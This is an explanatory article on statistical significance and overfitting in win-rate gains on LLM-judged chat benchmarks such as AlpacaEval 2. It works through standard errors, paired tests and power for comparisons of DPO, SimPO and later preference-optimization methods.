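# Statistical significance and overfitting in win-rate gains on chat model benchmarks

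## How chat benchmarks turn answers into a win rate

A chat benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring a language model's answers. The prompts are open-ended, like requests for advice, so there is no answer key. A second language model, the LLM judge, scores the answers instead. In the most common design, the judge compares the tested model's answer to each prompt with a fixed comparison model's answer and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of prompts on which it picks the tested model's answer. Researchers who propose a new way of training chat models usually support it by showing that its win rate is some number of percentage points higher than the old method's.

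In *AlphaDPO*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a typical claim, that their training method beat the best older method by an average of 3 points on AlpacaEval 2, the best known of these benchmarks. But the gains in their results table average 2.25 points, with gaps over the strongest older method of 2.8, 2.1, 3.1 and 1.0 points in the four training set-ups. These gaps are in length-controlled win rates, AlpacaEval's estimate of what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. In raw win rates, the new method ties with DPO, the standard method of this kind, at 38.1% on Llama 3 8B Instruct, and is behind it on Gemma 2 9B, with 66.1% against 66.9%.

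A gain of about 3 points has several possible explanations, and comparing the two win rates can't show which is right. People might like the new model's answers better. But a different set of prompts might have shown no gain, or a second training run of the same method might have scored 3 points lower. The method may have taught the model something that this judge rewards and a human reader would not. Or the researchers may have tried many settings and published the luckiest result. Benchmark overfitting means that a score rises because a model has come to fit a benchmark's prompts, judge or scoring rule, without its answers becoming better in general.

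### Preference optimization and DPO

Preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked better than the other. People can do the marking, but often another model does it. In *SimPO*, for example, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) had an instruction-trained model write five answers to each prompt, scored them with a small ranking model, and kept the best and worst as a pair.

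Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the standard method of this kind. It begins with two copies of a model and freezes one of them. Training then adjusts the other copy so that, measured against the frozen one, the better answer gains probability relative to the worse answer. Take the probability that the model in training gives to the better answer, divide it by the probability under the frozen copy, and call the ratio $\rho_w$. Let $\rho_l$ be the same ratio for the worse answer. The quantity that training pushes down is then

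$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta \, (\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. At the start the two copies agree, so both ratios equal 1 and the expression is $\log 2$, about 0.69. It falls as $\rho_w$ grows relative to $\rho_l$. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale and is a hyperparameter, a training setting that the researcher chooses.

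Many variants change part of this formula. SimPO drops the frozen copy and uses the average log probability per token (a token is a word or piece of a word). AlphaDPO starts from SimPO and adjusts how large a lead the better answer must have in each pair. Meng and colleagues compared nine training objectives in one table. With so many methods, often trained on the same data from the same starting models, a gap of 2 or 3 points can determine which one counts as the state of the art.

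### One prompt through AlpacaEval 2

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The benchmark has 805 instructions, which its makers chose to resemble what users typed into the public demo of Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. For example, an instruction might ask for a packing list for a week of hiking. The tested model writes its list, and the benchmark's software already has the comparison model GPT-4 Turbo's list saved in a file.

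The software then puts the two lists in random order, since judges can favour whichever answer comes first, and pastes them into a prompt for the judge, also GPT-4 Turbo, to pick the better one. In the first version of the benchmark, the judge's verdict counted as a whole vote. Version 2 converts the probabilities the judge gives to its possible verdicts into a number between 0 and 1, according to *AlpacaEval*, the documentation that accompanies the software. A value of 0.3 for the hiking prompt means the judge gave the tested model's list a 30% chance of being the better one.

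The same thing happens for the other 804 instructions, and the average is the win rate. Write $f(z_m, z_b, x)$ for the judge's probability that answer $z_m$ from the tested model $m$ beats answer $z_b$ from the comparison model $b$ on prompt $x$. Then

$$\text{winrate}(m, b) = 100 \cdot \frac{1}{805} \sum_{i=1}^{805} f(z_{m,i}, z_{b,i}, x_i)$$

AlpacaEval 2 averages degrees of preference, so its win rate is not exactly "the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model". For example, judgments of 0.9, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.1 on four prompts would give a win rate of 40%. If each judgment counted only as a win or a loss, the model would have one win in four, or 25%.

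With this formula, swapping the tested model and the comparison model changes the win rate to 100% minus its old value, and a model compared with itself gets exactly 50%. A score well below 50% means that the judge mostly preferred GPT-4 Turbo, but it doesn't necessarily mean that the tested model is weak, because in 2024 the judge preferred GPT-4 Turbo to nearly every other model. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had a raw win rate of 29.0% in the table that Dubois and colleagues published.

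When a paper reports 46.6% for a new method and 43.8% for an old one, the judge has compared each model's answers only with GPT-4 Turbo's, not with the other model's. The 2.8-point gap therefore doesn't mean that the judge would prefer the new model's answer to the old model's 52.8% of the time. In a direct comparison, the new model might win by more, for instance if its answers were better on many prompts where both models lose clearly to GPT-4 Turbo, because improvements there hardly change the average. It might also win by less, or lose.

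### Arena-Hard, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena

Papers on preference optimization often report two other benchmarks alongside AlpacaEval 2. Meng and colleagues give the specifications of all three.

| | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 805 instructions | 500 technical problems | 80 questions in 8 categories |
| Comparison model | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4-0314, an older GPT-4 | none |
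| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 or GPT-4 Turbo |
| Judge's task | compare two answers | compare two answers | grade one answer |
| Published figure | raw and length-controlled win rate | win rate | average grade from 1 to 10 |

A 30% win rate on Arena-Hard means something different from 30% on AlpacaEval 2, because Arena-Hard has harder prompts and a different opponent model. MT-Bench grades answers from 1 to 10 instead of producing a win rate, and its grades lie close together. Meng and colleagues trained Mistral 7B Instruct with nine methods. The resulting models' length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 range from 20.3% to 32.1%, but their average MT-Bench grades, with GPT-4 as judge, all fall between 7.5 and 7.8.

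Chatbot Arena replaces the LLM judge with people. A visitor to its website types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. The site converts these votes into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. The difference between two models' ratings corresponds to an expected win rate, so on the usual scale a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of direct comparisons. The prompts are whatever people ask that day, so nobody can study them in advance the way they can study the 805 instructions.

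Dubois and colleagues treat the Arena as a "silver standard" for automatic benchmarks to approximate. They don't call it gold, because internet voters may also judge by surface features and overlook problems such as factual errors. The Arena is also far too expensive for a laboratory that wants a score for every training run, whereas AlpacaEval 2 costs under 10 dollars and takes less than three minutes.

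### Standard error, confidence interval and p-value

Toss a coin 100 times and suppose it lands heads 56 times. Is it biased?

The best estimate of the coin's true rate is 56%, but another 100 tosses would give a somewhat different count. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the true rate. For a share $p$ out of $n$ tosses it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, here $\sqrt{0.56 \times 0.44 / 100}$, or about 5 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from about 46% to 66%. Over many repeats of the experiment, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate. This interval contains 50%, so the result is consistent with a fair coin.

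The p-value is the probability that a fair coin would land at least as far from 50 heads as the observed result, in either direction. For 56 heads, it is about 0.27. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. People often misread the p-value as the probability that the coin is fair, but calculating that would also require knowing how common biased coins are.

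If 1,000 tosses give 560 heads, the share is still 56%, but the standard error shrinks to 1.6 points, the interval runs from 53% to 59%, and the p-value is about 0.0002, so a fair coin is now a very poor explanation for the result. The standard error falls with the square root of the number of tosses, so halving it takes four times as many tosses.

A benchmark prompt works much like a coin toss. The AlpacaEval software calculates the standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the 805 preferences (how widely they scatter around their average) by $\sqrt{805}$. On the leaderboard of the benchmark's first version, the chat model Guanaco 65B had a win rate of 71.8% with a standard error of 1.6 points, which matches the coin formula. AlpacaEval 2 uses probabilities between 0 and 1, which scatter less than whole votes, so the coin formula gives an upper limit on the standard error of its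 raw win rates. With 805 prompts, this limit never exceeds 1.8 points. The confidence interval of a raw win rate near 45% may therefore extend up to 3.4 points to either side.

That interval is wider than the gain in the AlphaDPO paper, but it describes only one model's score, so it doesn't settle whether the gain is due to chance. When two models answer the same 805 prompts, some of the random variation in their scores is shared, because a prompt that GPT-4 Turbo happened to answer badly raises both scores. This shared variation cancels in the difference. Calculating the standard error of the difference therefore requires the judgments of both models' answers to each prompt, but a results table contains only the averages.

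### Where the error comes from

The standard error that the software prints mainly reflects the choice of prompts. It estimates how far the score might have moved if the benchmark's makers had drawn 805 other instructions of the same kind. The documentation warns that these instructions may not represent advanced uses of language models, and results on simple requests can't establish how a model does on difficult ones.

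Judges also introduce error. Some of it is random, since a judge may reach a different verdict when the two answers are shown in the other order. Random errors average out over many prompts, but a consistent preference does not. If a judge favors long answers, going from 805 prompts to 8,000 would only measure that preference more precisely. The MT-Bench results of Meng and colleagues show how much scores can depend on the judge. For models trained from Mistral 7B Instruct, GPT-4 gave IPO an average of 7.8 and SimPO 7.6, while GPT-4 Turbo gave IPO 6.4 and SimPO 6.6. Both scores dropped by a point or more, and the order of the two methods reversed. With gaps of 0.2 on eighty questions, the reversal may be due to chance, in which case these scores can't reliably rank the two methods.

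Win rates also vary between training runs. Training involves random choices, such as the order in which the model sees the data, and a number called the seed determines them. With a new seed, the same method produces a slightly different model with a slightly different win rate. The standard error over prompts doesn't include this variation because it treats the trained model as fixed. If a method's score varies by 2 points from seed to seed, comparing two methods with one run each gives weaker evidence about the methods than it seems to. Only repeated runs would show how large this variation is. The main table of Wu and colleagues gives one number for each method, set-up and metric.

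Selection is the hardest source of error for outsiders to see. If you toss twenty fair coins 100 times each, the one with the most heads will typically show about 59. Someone who reports only that coin, and computes a standard error as if there had been no others, will seem to have evidence that it is biased. A researcher who trains twenty versions of a model with different hyperparameters, scores them all on AlpacaEval 2 for a few dollars each, and publishes the best is in the same position, having used the benchmark both to choose the model and to test it.

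Tuning is legitimate, and Meng and colleagues found it crucial for every method they tried. Beating an untuned older method is weak evidence that a new one is better. Wu and colleagues say they tuned each older method thoroughly and reported its best performance, which is fair if the new method gets equal treatment. But they also write that their method's extra hyperparameter needed different settings on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard for the best results. Finding this out requires comparing benchmark scores for several settings. How much of a 3-point gain can come from picking the best score depends on how many versions the researchers tried and how much the scores vary by chance.

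### The benchmarks in late 2026

Research on preference optimization still relies on these scores. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reported results on all three benchmarks for a method that applies DPO only to pairs with a clear winner. *ξ-DPO* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, and reported length-controlled win rates 1.9 to 3.3 points above SimPO's in four set-ups. The gaps over AlphaDPO are smaller, and in one set-up AlphaDPO is ahead by 1.2 points. The paper also reports a "12.0% relative improvement in win rate" over AlphaDPO on Mistral, which is a gain of 3.9 points, from 32.6% to 36.5%.

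The AlpacaEval 2 figures for the older methods in Fan and colleagues' table match those in the AlphaDPO paper to the last decimal. Fan and colleagues probably copied them instead of running the models and the judge again. This is common and saves money, but if SimPO's 43.8% on Llama 3 was low by chance, every later paper that copies it uses a baseline that is slightly too easy to beat.

A model's score can change when researchers evaluate it again. Pang and colleagues downloaded the models that Meng and colleagues had released and re-evaluated them. For what appears to be the same starting model, a Llama 3 8B before any preference optimization, they report a raw win rate of 10.2% on AlpacaEval 2, while Meng and colleagues reported 4.6%. A different judge or different settings for generating the answers could explain the difference. It is larger than most of the gains that such papers report,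 so comparing scores from different papers is of little use.

Most people can no longer run AlpacaEval 2 with its original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo called gpt-4-1106-preview that only OpenAI can serve. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page gives March 26, 2026 as the date access ended, but it also listed the model for shutdown on October 23, 2026. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user pointed out the double entry and wrote that the model was already gone. By November 2026 both dates had passed, and OpenAI no longer listed the model as awaiting shutdown. After a shutdown, a model no longer accepts requests through the standard interface, though OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity.

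OpenAI retired Arena-Hard's comparison model, GPT-4-0314, on the same day in March, and was due to retire the version of GPT-4 behind the plain name "gpt-4" in October. Losing a comparison model does little harm as long as its answers are saved, but losing a judge matters more because a judge has to read every new answer. In the documentation for EvalScope, a toolkit for running benchmarks, the default judge for AlpacaEval is gpt-4-1106-preview, which no longer works through OpenAI's standard interface.

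Researchers can still reanalyse old judgments if someone saved them, as the AlpacaEval software does by default, but they can't score a new model on the old scale. MT-Bench grades fell by a point or more when GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-4 as the judge, so a substitute judge's scores can't be expected to match the published ones to within 3 points, even though they have the same name.

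## SimPO against DPO on AlpacaEval 2: is the gain larger than chance?

Researchers still compare new preference-optimization methods with SimPO. Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2024 and claimed that it beats DPO by up to 6.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. They call the gain significant but report no test. An appendix to their paper gives an error estimate for every raw win rate, so readers can do most or all of the test themselves.

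### What SimPO changes in DPO's loss

DPO's loss, the quantity that its training pushes down, is

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, (\log \rho_w - \log \rho_l)\big)$$

with the logistic function $\sigma$, the scale $\beta$, and the ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ that set the model's probabilities for the better and the worse answer against the frozen copy's. SimPO uses the model's own probabilities instead. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and call the better answer $y_w$ and the worse one $y_l$. If $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer, its average log probability per token is

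$$a(y) = \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

and SimPO's loss is

$$L_{\text{SimPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta \, (a(y_w) - a(y_l)) - \gamma\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin, a lead that the better answer should have.

SimPO drops DPO's frozen copy of the model. Meng and colleagues argue that the copy makes DPO train for the wrong thing, because DPO's loss depends only on how far the model has moved from it. For example, suppose the copy gives the better of two equally long answers an average log probability of −1.2 per token and the worse one −0.8, and training moves these to −1.0 and −0.9. DPO's loss has fallen, but the model still gives the worse answer the higher probability. This matters because the model writes answers for users without the frozen copy. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's measure ranked correctly, the trained model still gave the worse answer the higher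 average log probability.

SimPO's other big change is to divide an answer's log probability by its length. The log probability is a sum over tokens, and every extra token makes it more negative. Ten tokens with a probability of 0.5 each sum to −6.9, and twenty tokens with a probability of 0.6 each sum to −10.2, so the longer answer scores lower even though each of its tokens was more probable. The averages are −0.69 and −0.51, so the longer answer scores higher after dividing by length.

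The margin $\gamma$ is one more hyperparameter to tune. The SimPO run for Llama 3 8B Instruct used $\beta = 2.5$ and $\gamma = 1.4$, so the loss falls to $\log 2$, where DPO's loss starts, only once the better answer's average log probability is 0.56 higher than the worse answer's.

Dropping the copy also cuts running time by roughly 20% and memory use by about 10%, compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. That would make SimPO attractive even if the two methods tied on win rate.

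### The scores in four set-ups

Meng and colleagues compared the methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, with two set-ups for each. In the Base set-ups, they used public data to teach a pretrained model to chat, then trained it on UltraFeedback, a public set of preference pairs. In the Instruct set-ups, they started from the developer's released chat model and built new preference pairs from its answers. The table gives win rates in percent, with the published error of each raw win rate in parentheses.

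| Set-up | DPO, length-controlled | SimPO, length-controlled | Gap | DPO, raw | SimPO, raw | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Base | 15.1 | 21.5 | 6.4 | 12.5 (1.0) | 20.8 (1.2) | 8.3 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 26.8 | 32.1 | 5.3 | 24.9 (1.3) | 34.8 (1.4) | 9.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 18.2 | 22.0 | 3.8 | 15.5 (1.1) | 20.3 (1.2) | 4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 40.3 | 44.7 | 4.4 | 37.9 (1.4) | 40.5 (1.4) | 2.6 |

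SimPO is ahead in every row, and the advertised 6.4 points is the largest of the four length-controlled gaps. SimPO's lead over the best of the eight older methods in each set-up, which isn't always DPO, is only 3.6 to 4.8 points. On Arena-Hard it leads DPO by 1.2 to 7.5 points, and on MT-Bench, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the two differ by at most 0.3 on the 1 to 10 scale.

The last row is the most interesting to test because it has the strongest models and the smallest raw gap, and a gap of that size is typical of what later papers claim.

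### The error of a single score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, set out the statistics for this kind of comparison. Miller, who works at Anthropic, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary pool of questions. The aim is to estimate a model's average score over the whole pool. If $s_i$ is the score on question $i$, $\bar{s}$ the average and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error is

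$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(s_i - \bar{s})^2}$$

When every score is 0 or 1, this becomes (for a large $n$) the coin formula $\sqrt{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})/n}$.

The pool is hypothetical, since AlpacaEval's 805 instructions came from five existing datasets and nobody drew them at random. The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, and Miller gives a different one for questions that come in related groups. Still, we can't treat the choice of prompts as a matter of chance without some assumption of this kind.

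For SimPO's raw win rate of 40.5%, the coin formula gives a standard error of 1.7 points, while the published value is 1.4. Meng and colleagues label the column "standard deviation", but it only makes sense as a standard error, since a standard deviation of 1.4 points would mean that the judge returned nearly the same probability on all 805 prompts. The published value is lower because AlpacaEval 2 averages the judge's probabilities instead of whole votes. The variance of a set of scores is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Squaring doesn't change votes of 0 and 1, so their variance is $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$. Squaring a probability between 0 and 1 makes it smaller, so probabilities with the same average have a lower variance.

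A standard error of 1.4 points on 805 prompts implies that individual preferences have a standard deviation of about 40 points. If each preference were a whole vote for one model or the other, the standard deviation at the same win rate would be 49 points, and the benchmark would need about 1,230 prompts to be as precise. People sometimes apply the coin formula to fractional scores, which makes their error bars too wide. Miller points out that Meta's technical report on Llama 3 does this.

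### Testing the Llama 3 gap without pairing

Suppose you have only the two averages and their standard errors. The standard error of the difference between models $A$ and $B$ is then

$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

With a standard error of 1.4 points for each model, the standard error of the gap is $\sqrt{1.96 + 1.96}$, or about 2.0 points. Dividing the gap by this number gives the z-score, the number of standard errors between the gap and zero. A z-score beyond 1.96 in either direction corresponds to a p-value below 0.05.

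The raw gap of 2.6 points is weak evidence that SimPO is better than DPO. It has a z-score of 1.3 and a p-value of 0.19, so if the two models had the same average over the whole pool of prompts, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 19% of the time.

The length-controlled gap of 4.4 points does better. If its errors are also about 1.4, its z-score is 2.2 and the p-value is 0.03.

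In this second case, it is wrong to conclude that the difference isn't significant because the two confidence intervals overlap. The 95% interval around SimPO's 44.7% runs from 42.0% to 47.4%, and the one around DPO's 40.3% runs from 37.6% to 43.0%. The error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared errors, which is smaller than the two errors added together. Two scores whose intervals don't overlap are therefore significantly different, but if the intervals overlap a little, the difference may or may not be significant.

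### The paired test

The calculation above assumes that each model answered its own random set of prompts, but both answered the same 805, so we can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose one model scores 0.9, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on five prompts, and another scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 on the same five. Each model's scores vary widely, so each average has a large standard error. But the first model leads by 0.1 on every prompt, so it is clearly better on prompts like these.

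A paired test therefore works with the difference on each prompt, $d_i = s_{A,i} - s_{B,i}$, and applies the standard-error formula to these 805 differences. Miller also gives a version that needs only the two ordinary standard errors and the correlation $r$ between the models' scores:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2 - 2\, r\, \text{SE}_A \text{SE}_B}$$

The correlation is 1 if the two models' scores rise and fall together perfectly from prompt to prompt, and 0 if they are unrelated. Nobody seems to have published it for SimPO and DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. It is probably positive, since both models started as the same chat model, trained on the same preference pairs, and were compared with the same GPT-4 Turbo answers by the same judge. But both generated their answers at a temperature of 0.9. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token,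 and at 0.9 a model can write quite different answers to the same prompt on different tries. This randomness is independent between the two models, so it lowers the correlation.

Here is what the raw gap of 2.6 points looks like for several values.

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.98 | 1.31 | 0.19 |
| 0.3 | 1.66 | 1.57 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 1.40 | 1.86 | 0.06 |
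| 0.7 | 1.08 | 2.40 | 0.02 |

The gain becomes statistically significant at a correlation of about 0.55. At 0.5, rounding alone could change the result, because a gap of 2.7 points with standard errors of 1.35 would round to nearly the same published figures and give a z-score of 2.0.

So whether SimPO's raw lead on this model is significant depends on the correlation between SimPO's and DPO's scores, which the paper doesn't report. The AlpacaEval software saves every judgment, so computing the correlation takes one line of code. Miller recommends that authors who evaluate two or more models publish the differences, their paired standard errors and the correlations.

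Other evidence suggests caution about this raw gap. When Meng and colleagues repeated the experiment a few weeks later with a stronger model ranking the training answers, DPO and SimPO tied at a raw win rate of 47.5%. They note that differences between methods shrink when the starting model is strong and the training data are good. *AlphaPO* (Gupta, Tang and colleagues, 2025) also reports nearly equal scores for the two methods, 36.9% and 36.8%, on the original kind of data.

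### Does the length-controlled win rate have its own error?

The unpaired z-score of 2.2 that made the length-controlled comparison look safer used the raw win rate's error of 1.4. The appendix table of Meng and colleagues has only one error column, which they define as the error of the win rate, and it reports no error for the length-controlled figure.

The standard error of 1.4 may not apply to the length-controlled rate. A raw win rate is an average of 805 numbers, so the formulas above apply directly. The length-controlled rate is a prediction from a statistical model fitted to the judgments, so its error depends on how precisely the data determine that fit, and could be larger or smaller than 1.4. One way to estimate it is the bootstrap, which draws 805 prompts at random from the 805, allowing repeats, recomputes the length-controlled rate, and repeats this a thousand times to measure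 how much the results vary. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for plain averages but makes an exception for complicated estimates, and the length-controlled rate is one. A paired test would recompute both models' rates on the same redrawn prompts each time and measure how much the difference varies.

Without the judgments, the best available check is how far off the borrowed value could be before the gap stopped being significant. The 4.4-point gap stays significant without pairing as long as each length-controlled rate has a standard error below about 1.6 points. With pairing and a correlation of 0.5, the limit is 2.2 points. These limits leave a fair amount of room for error, and the gap was larger in the repeat experiment with better training data, at 5.5 points (53.7% against 48.2%). I would therefore be surprised if SimPO's length-controlled lead on this model were only due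 to luck in the choice of prompts.

With two win rates to test, the chance of a false alarm rises above 5% if researchers can decide which one matters after seeing the results. They can avoid this by choosing the main measure beforehand. Most papers in this area now lead with the length-controlled rate, which at least makes the choice predictable.

### The other three set-ups

On Mistral 7B Base, the gain is statistically significant even without accounting for the correlation between the two models' scores. SimPO's raw win rate is 20.8% and DPO's is 12.5%, with standard errors of 1.2 and 1.0 points. The unpaired standard error of the difference is therefore 1.6 points, and the 8.3-point gap has a z-score of 5.3. If the two models were equally good, a gap that large would occur by chance about once in ten million tries. The z-score is 5.2 on Mistral 7B Instruct and 2.9 on Llama 3 8B Base,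 where the p-value is 0.003. Pairing would increase all three z-scores unless the correlation were negative, which seems unlikely.

The four set-ups share the same 805 prompts, so they aren't four independent confirmations. If the list happens to contain many requests of a kind that SimPO's training helps with, SimPO will have an advantage in all four. Their agreement is better evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular starting model.

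Meng and colleagues write that SimPO's length normalization and margin are both "crucial". The results clearly support this for the normalization. Without it, the length-controlled win rate drops from 21.5% to 11.9% on Mistral 7B Base and from 32.1% to 19.1% on Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting the margin to zero lowers the Base model's score by 4.7 points. On the Instruct model, it lowers the length-controlled rate by 1.2 points and the raw rate by 0.6. Both drops are smaller than the error of a single score, so the data can't show that the margin has any effect in that set-up.

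Meng and colleagues also add length normalization to DPO itself. On Mistral 7B Base, this modified DPO reaches a length-controlled win rate of 21.0%, half a point behind SimPO. So most of SimPO's 6.4-point gain over DPO there may come from the normalization, with removing the frozen copy contributing little. But on Mistral 7B Instruct the same modification makes DPO worse by 5.1 points, and I don't see a simple explanation for both results. Meng and colleagues suggest that normalization helps when the better answers in the training data tend to be longer, as they do in the Base set-up.

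### How small a gain can 805 prompts detect?

A p-value helps judge a result that already exists. Before running a benchmark, it is more useful to know whether the benchmark can detect the improvement you hope for. The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a real difference of a given size exists. The usual target is 80%.

Miller gives the number of questions required as

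$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_\beta)^2 \left(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\right)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to be detected. For a significance level of 5% and a power of 80%, $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 and $z_\beta$ is 0.84, which sum to 2.80. (This $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real difference, not the $\beta$ in the DPO loss.) The large bracket is the variance of the prompt-by-prompt difference, split by cause. In it, $\omega^2$ is how much the models' true lead varies from prompt to prompt, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the noise from each model writing a different answer on each try, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per prompt, both 1 in AlpacaEval.

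Rearranged, the formula gives a smallest detectable difference of 2.80 times the standard error of the difference. With standard errors of 1.4 points per model, as in the Llama 3 8B Instruct set-up, this is about 5.5 points for an unpaired test and 3.9 points for a paired test at a correlation of 0.5. Detecting a real gain of 2 points with a paired test would take about 3,100 prompts, nearly four times as many as AlpacaEval has. A gain of 3 points would take about 1,400 prompts, and a gain of 1 point more than 12,000.

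Miller works an example with different assumptions and concludes that a benchmark needs 969 questions to detect a 3-point difference, so new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The calculation seems to contain an error. It assumes that each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and that the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.5, but it takes the variance of the difference to be 1/9. The paired formula gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The advice to write longer benchmarks still holds, because real judgments vary more than the scores in that example.

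Low power can also inflate published gains. Suppose a new method is truly 2 points better, and researchers test it on 805 prompts with a paired standard error of 1.4. They have about a 30% chance of a significant result, which requires an observed gap of at least 2.7 points. Every significant result in the right direction therefore overstates the true gain by a third or more. If journals and conferences prefer significant results, or if researchers drop methods that look unpromising, published gains will be too large on average, even when every method works and everyone is honest.

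### Answering each prompt more than once

Adding prompts to an established benchmark isn't practical, since the scores would no longer be comparable with old ones. Having each model answer every prompt several times is practical. Miller splits a score into $s_i = x_i + \epsilon_i$, where $x_i$ is the model's average score on prompt $i$ over many tries and $\epsilon_i$ is the luck of one try. With $K$ answers per prompt, the variance of the overall average is

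$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{K}\right)$$

where $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of the luck on prompt $i$ and $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over prompts. Repeated answers shrink the second term and leave the first alone. In one of the worked examples, with right-or-wrong questions of evenly spread difficulty, luck makes up two thirds of the variance. Two answers per question then remove a third of the total, four answers remove half, and no number of answers can remove more than two thirds.

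How much sampling several answers per prompt would help on AlpacaEval 2 depends on how much of the variance of the difference comes from chance variation among a model's answers to the same prompt. Results tables don't show this share. If it were half, four answers per prompt would lower the smallest detectable gain from 3.9 points to 3.1. Each scoring costs under 10 dollars, so four would cost less than 40 dollars a model, which is cheap compared with training on eight H100 processors, as Meng and colleagues did.

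AlpacaEval 2 already does something similar for its judge. It uses the judge's probability directly, which has the same effect as averaging infinitely many verdicts. This caused the drop from 1.7 to 1.4 points, but it doesn't reduce the randomness in the tested model's own answer.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to zero as an easier way to get rid of luck. At zero, the model always picks its most probable token, so it writes the same answer every time. It will always get a true-or-false question right if it used to do so 60% of the time, and always get it wrong if it used to be right 40% of the time. This removes the luck but moves the scores to the extremes, and in the worked example the variance between questions triples. The benchmark is also now measuring a model with different behaviour. The SimPO experiments used temperatures between 0.5 and 0.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and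 a temperature of zero on Arena-Hard.

### Error bars and the word "significant"

Most gains claimed since SimPO have been smaller than the gaps in its table. The AlphaDPO paper reported gains of 1.0 to 3.1 points, and Fan and colleagues claimed 1.9 to 3.3 points over SimPO in 2026. An observed gap must be about 2.7 points to be significant with a paired standard error of 1.4, or about 3.9 points without pairing. The significance of many of these gains therefore depends on the correlation between the two models' scores, and some gains are too small to be significant under any plausible assumption.

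Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, are among those who do publish error estimates. Their method, BPO, replaces the logarithm in the loss with a wider family of functions. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, SimPO with BPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9%, against 53.7% for plain SimPO, and they call the gains "substantial". An appendix meant to let readers judge statistical significance gives an error of 1.5 points for BPO's raw win rate. It gives no errors for SimPO or any other older method on Llama 3, because Kim and colleagues took those scores from the SimPO paper, which reported none for that experiment.

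If SimPO's error is also about 1.5, the 2.2-point length-controlled gap has a z-score of 1.0 unpaired and 1.5 at a correlation of 0.5. It would be significant only at a correlation above 0.7. The raw gap on the same model is 4.0 points and passes a paired test, with a z-score of 2.7. The Llama 3 result therefore supports the headline claim of a state-of-the-art length-controlled score less strongly than it supports a raw gain. On Mistral 7B, the length-controlled gain is larger than the raw gain, at 2.2 points compared with 0.1.

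The same paper has a more extreme case outside AlpacaEval, in a dialogue experiment with a small model, Pythia 2.8B. GPT-4 compared each method's responses with the dataset's preferred answers on 100 test prompts. BPO's best version won 57.0% of comparisons and DPO won 48.5%, a difference the results table lists as a 17.5% improvement. Each win rate has a standard error of up to 5 points, so the 8.5-point gap has an unpaired z-score of only about 1.2.

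Gupta and colleagues changed the shape of SimPO's reward function, the part of the loss that turns an answer's probability into a score. They report a relative improvement of 7% to 10% over SimPO on two models. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, the length-controlled win rate rose 3.3 points, from 42.1% to 45.4%. Their main results table has no error estimates. If each win rate has a standard error of 1.4 points, the gap has a z-score of 1.7 unpaired and 2.4 paired with a correlation of 0.5, so the choice of prompts probably doesn't fully explain it. With better training data, the gap on the same model falls to 1.4 points. They write that performance "can be significantly improved" by choosing their new hyperparameter well, but they report no significance test for this claim.

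An appendix figure compares the number of AlpacaEval prompts on which their model scored higher than SimPO's with the number on which it scored lower, and their model is ahead. These counts are all that a sign test, a simple paired test, requires, but they did not run one. If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to score higher on any given prompt, and with 805 prompts and no ties, a split of 431 to 374 or wider would be significant. The sign test ignores how large each lead is, so it answers a slightly different question from the win rate.

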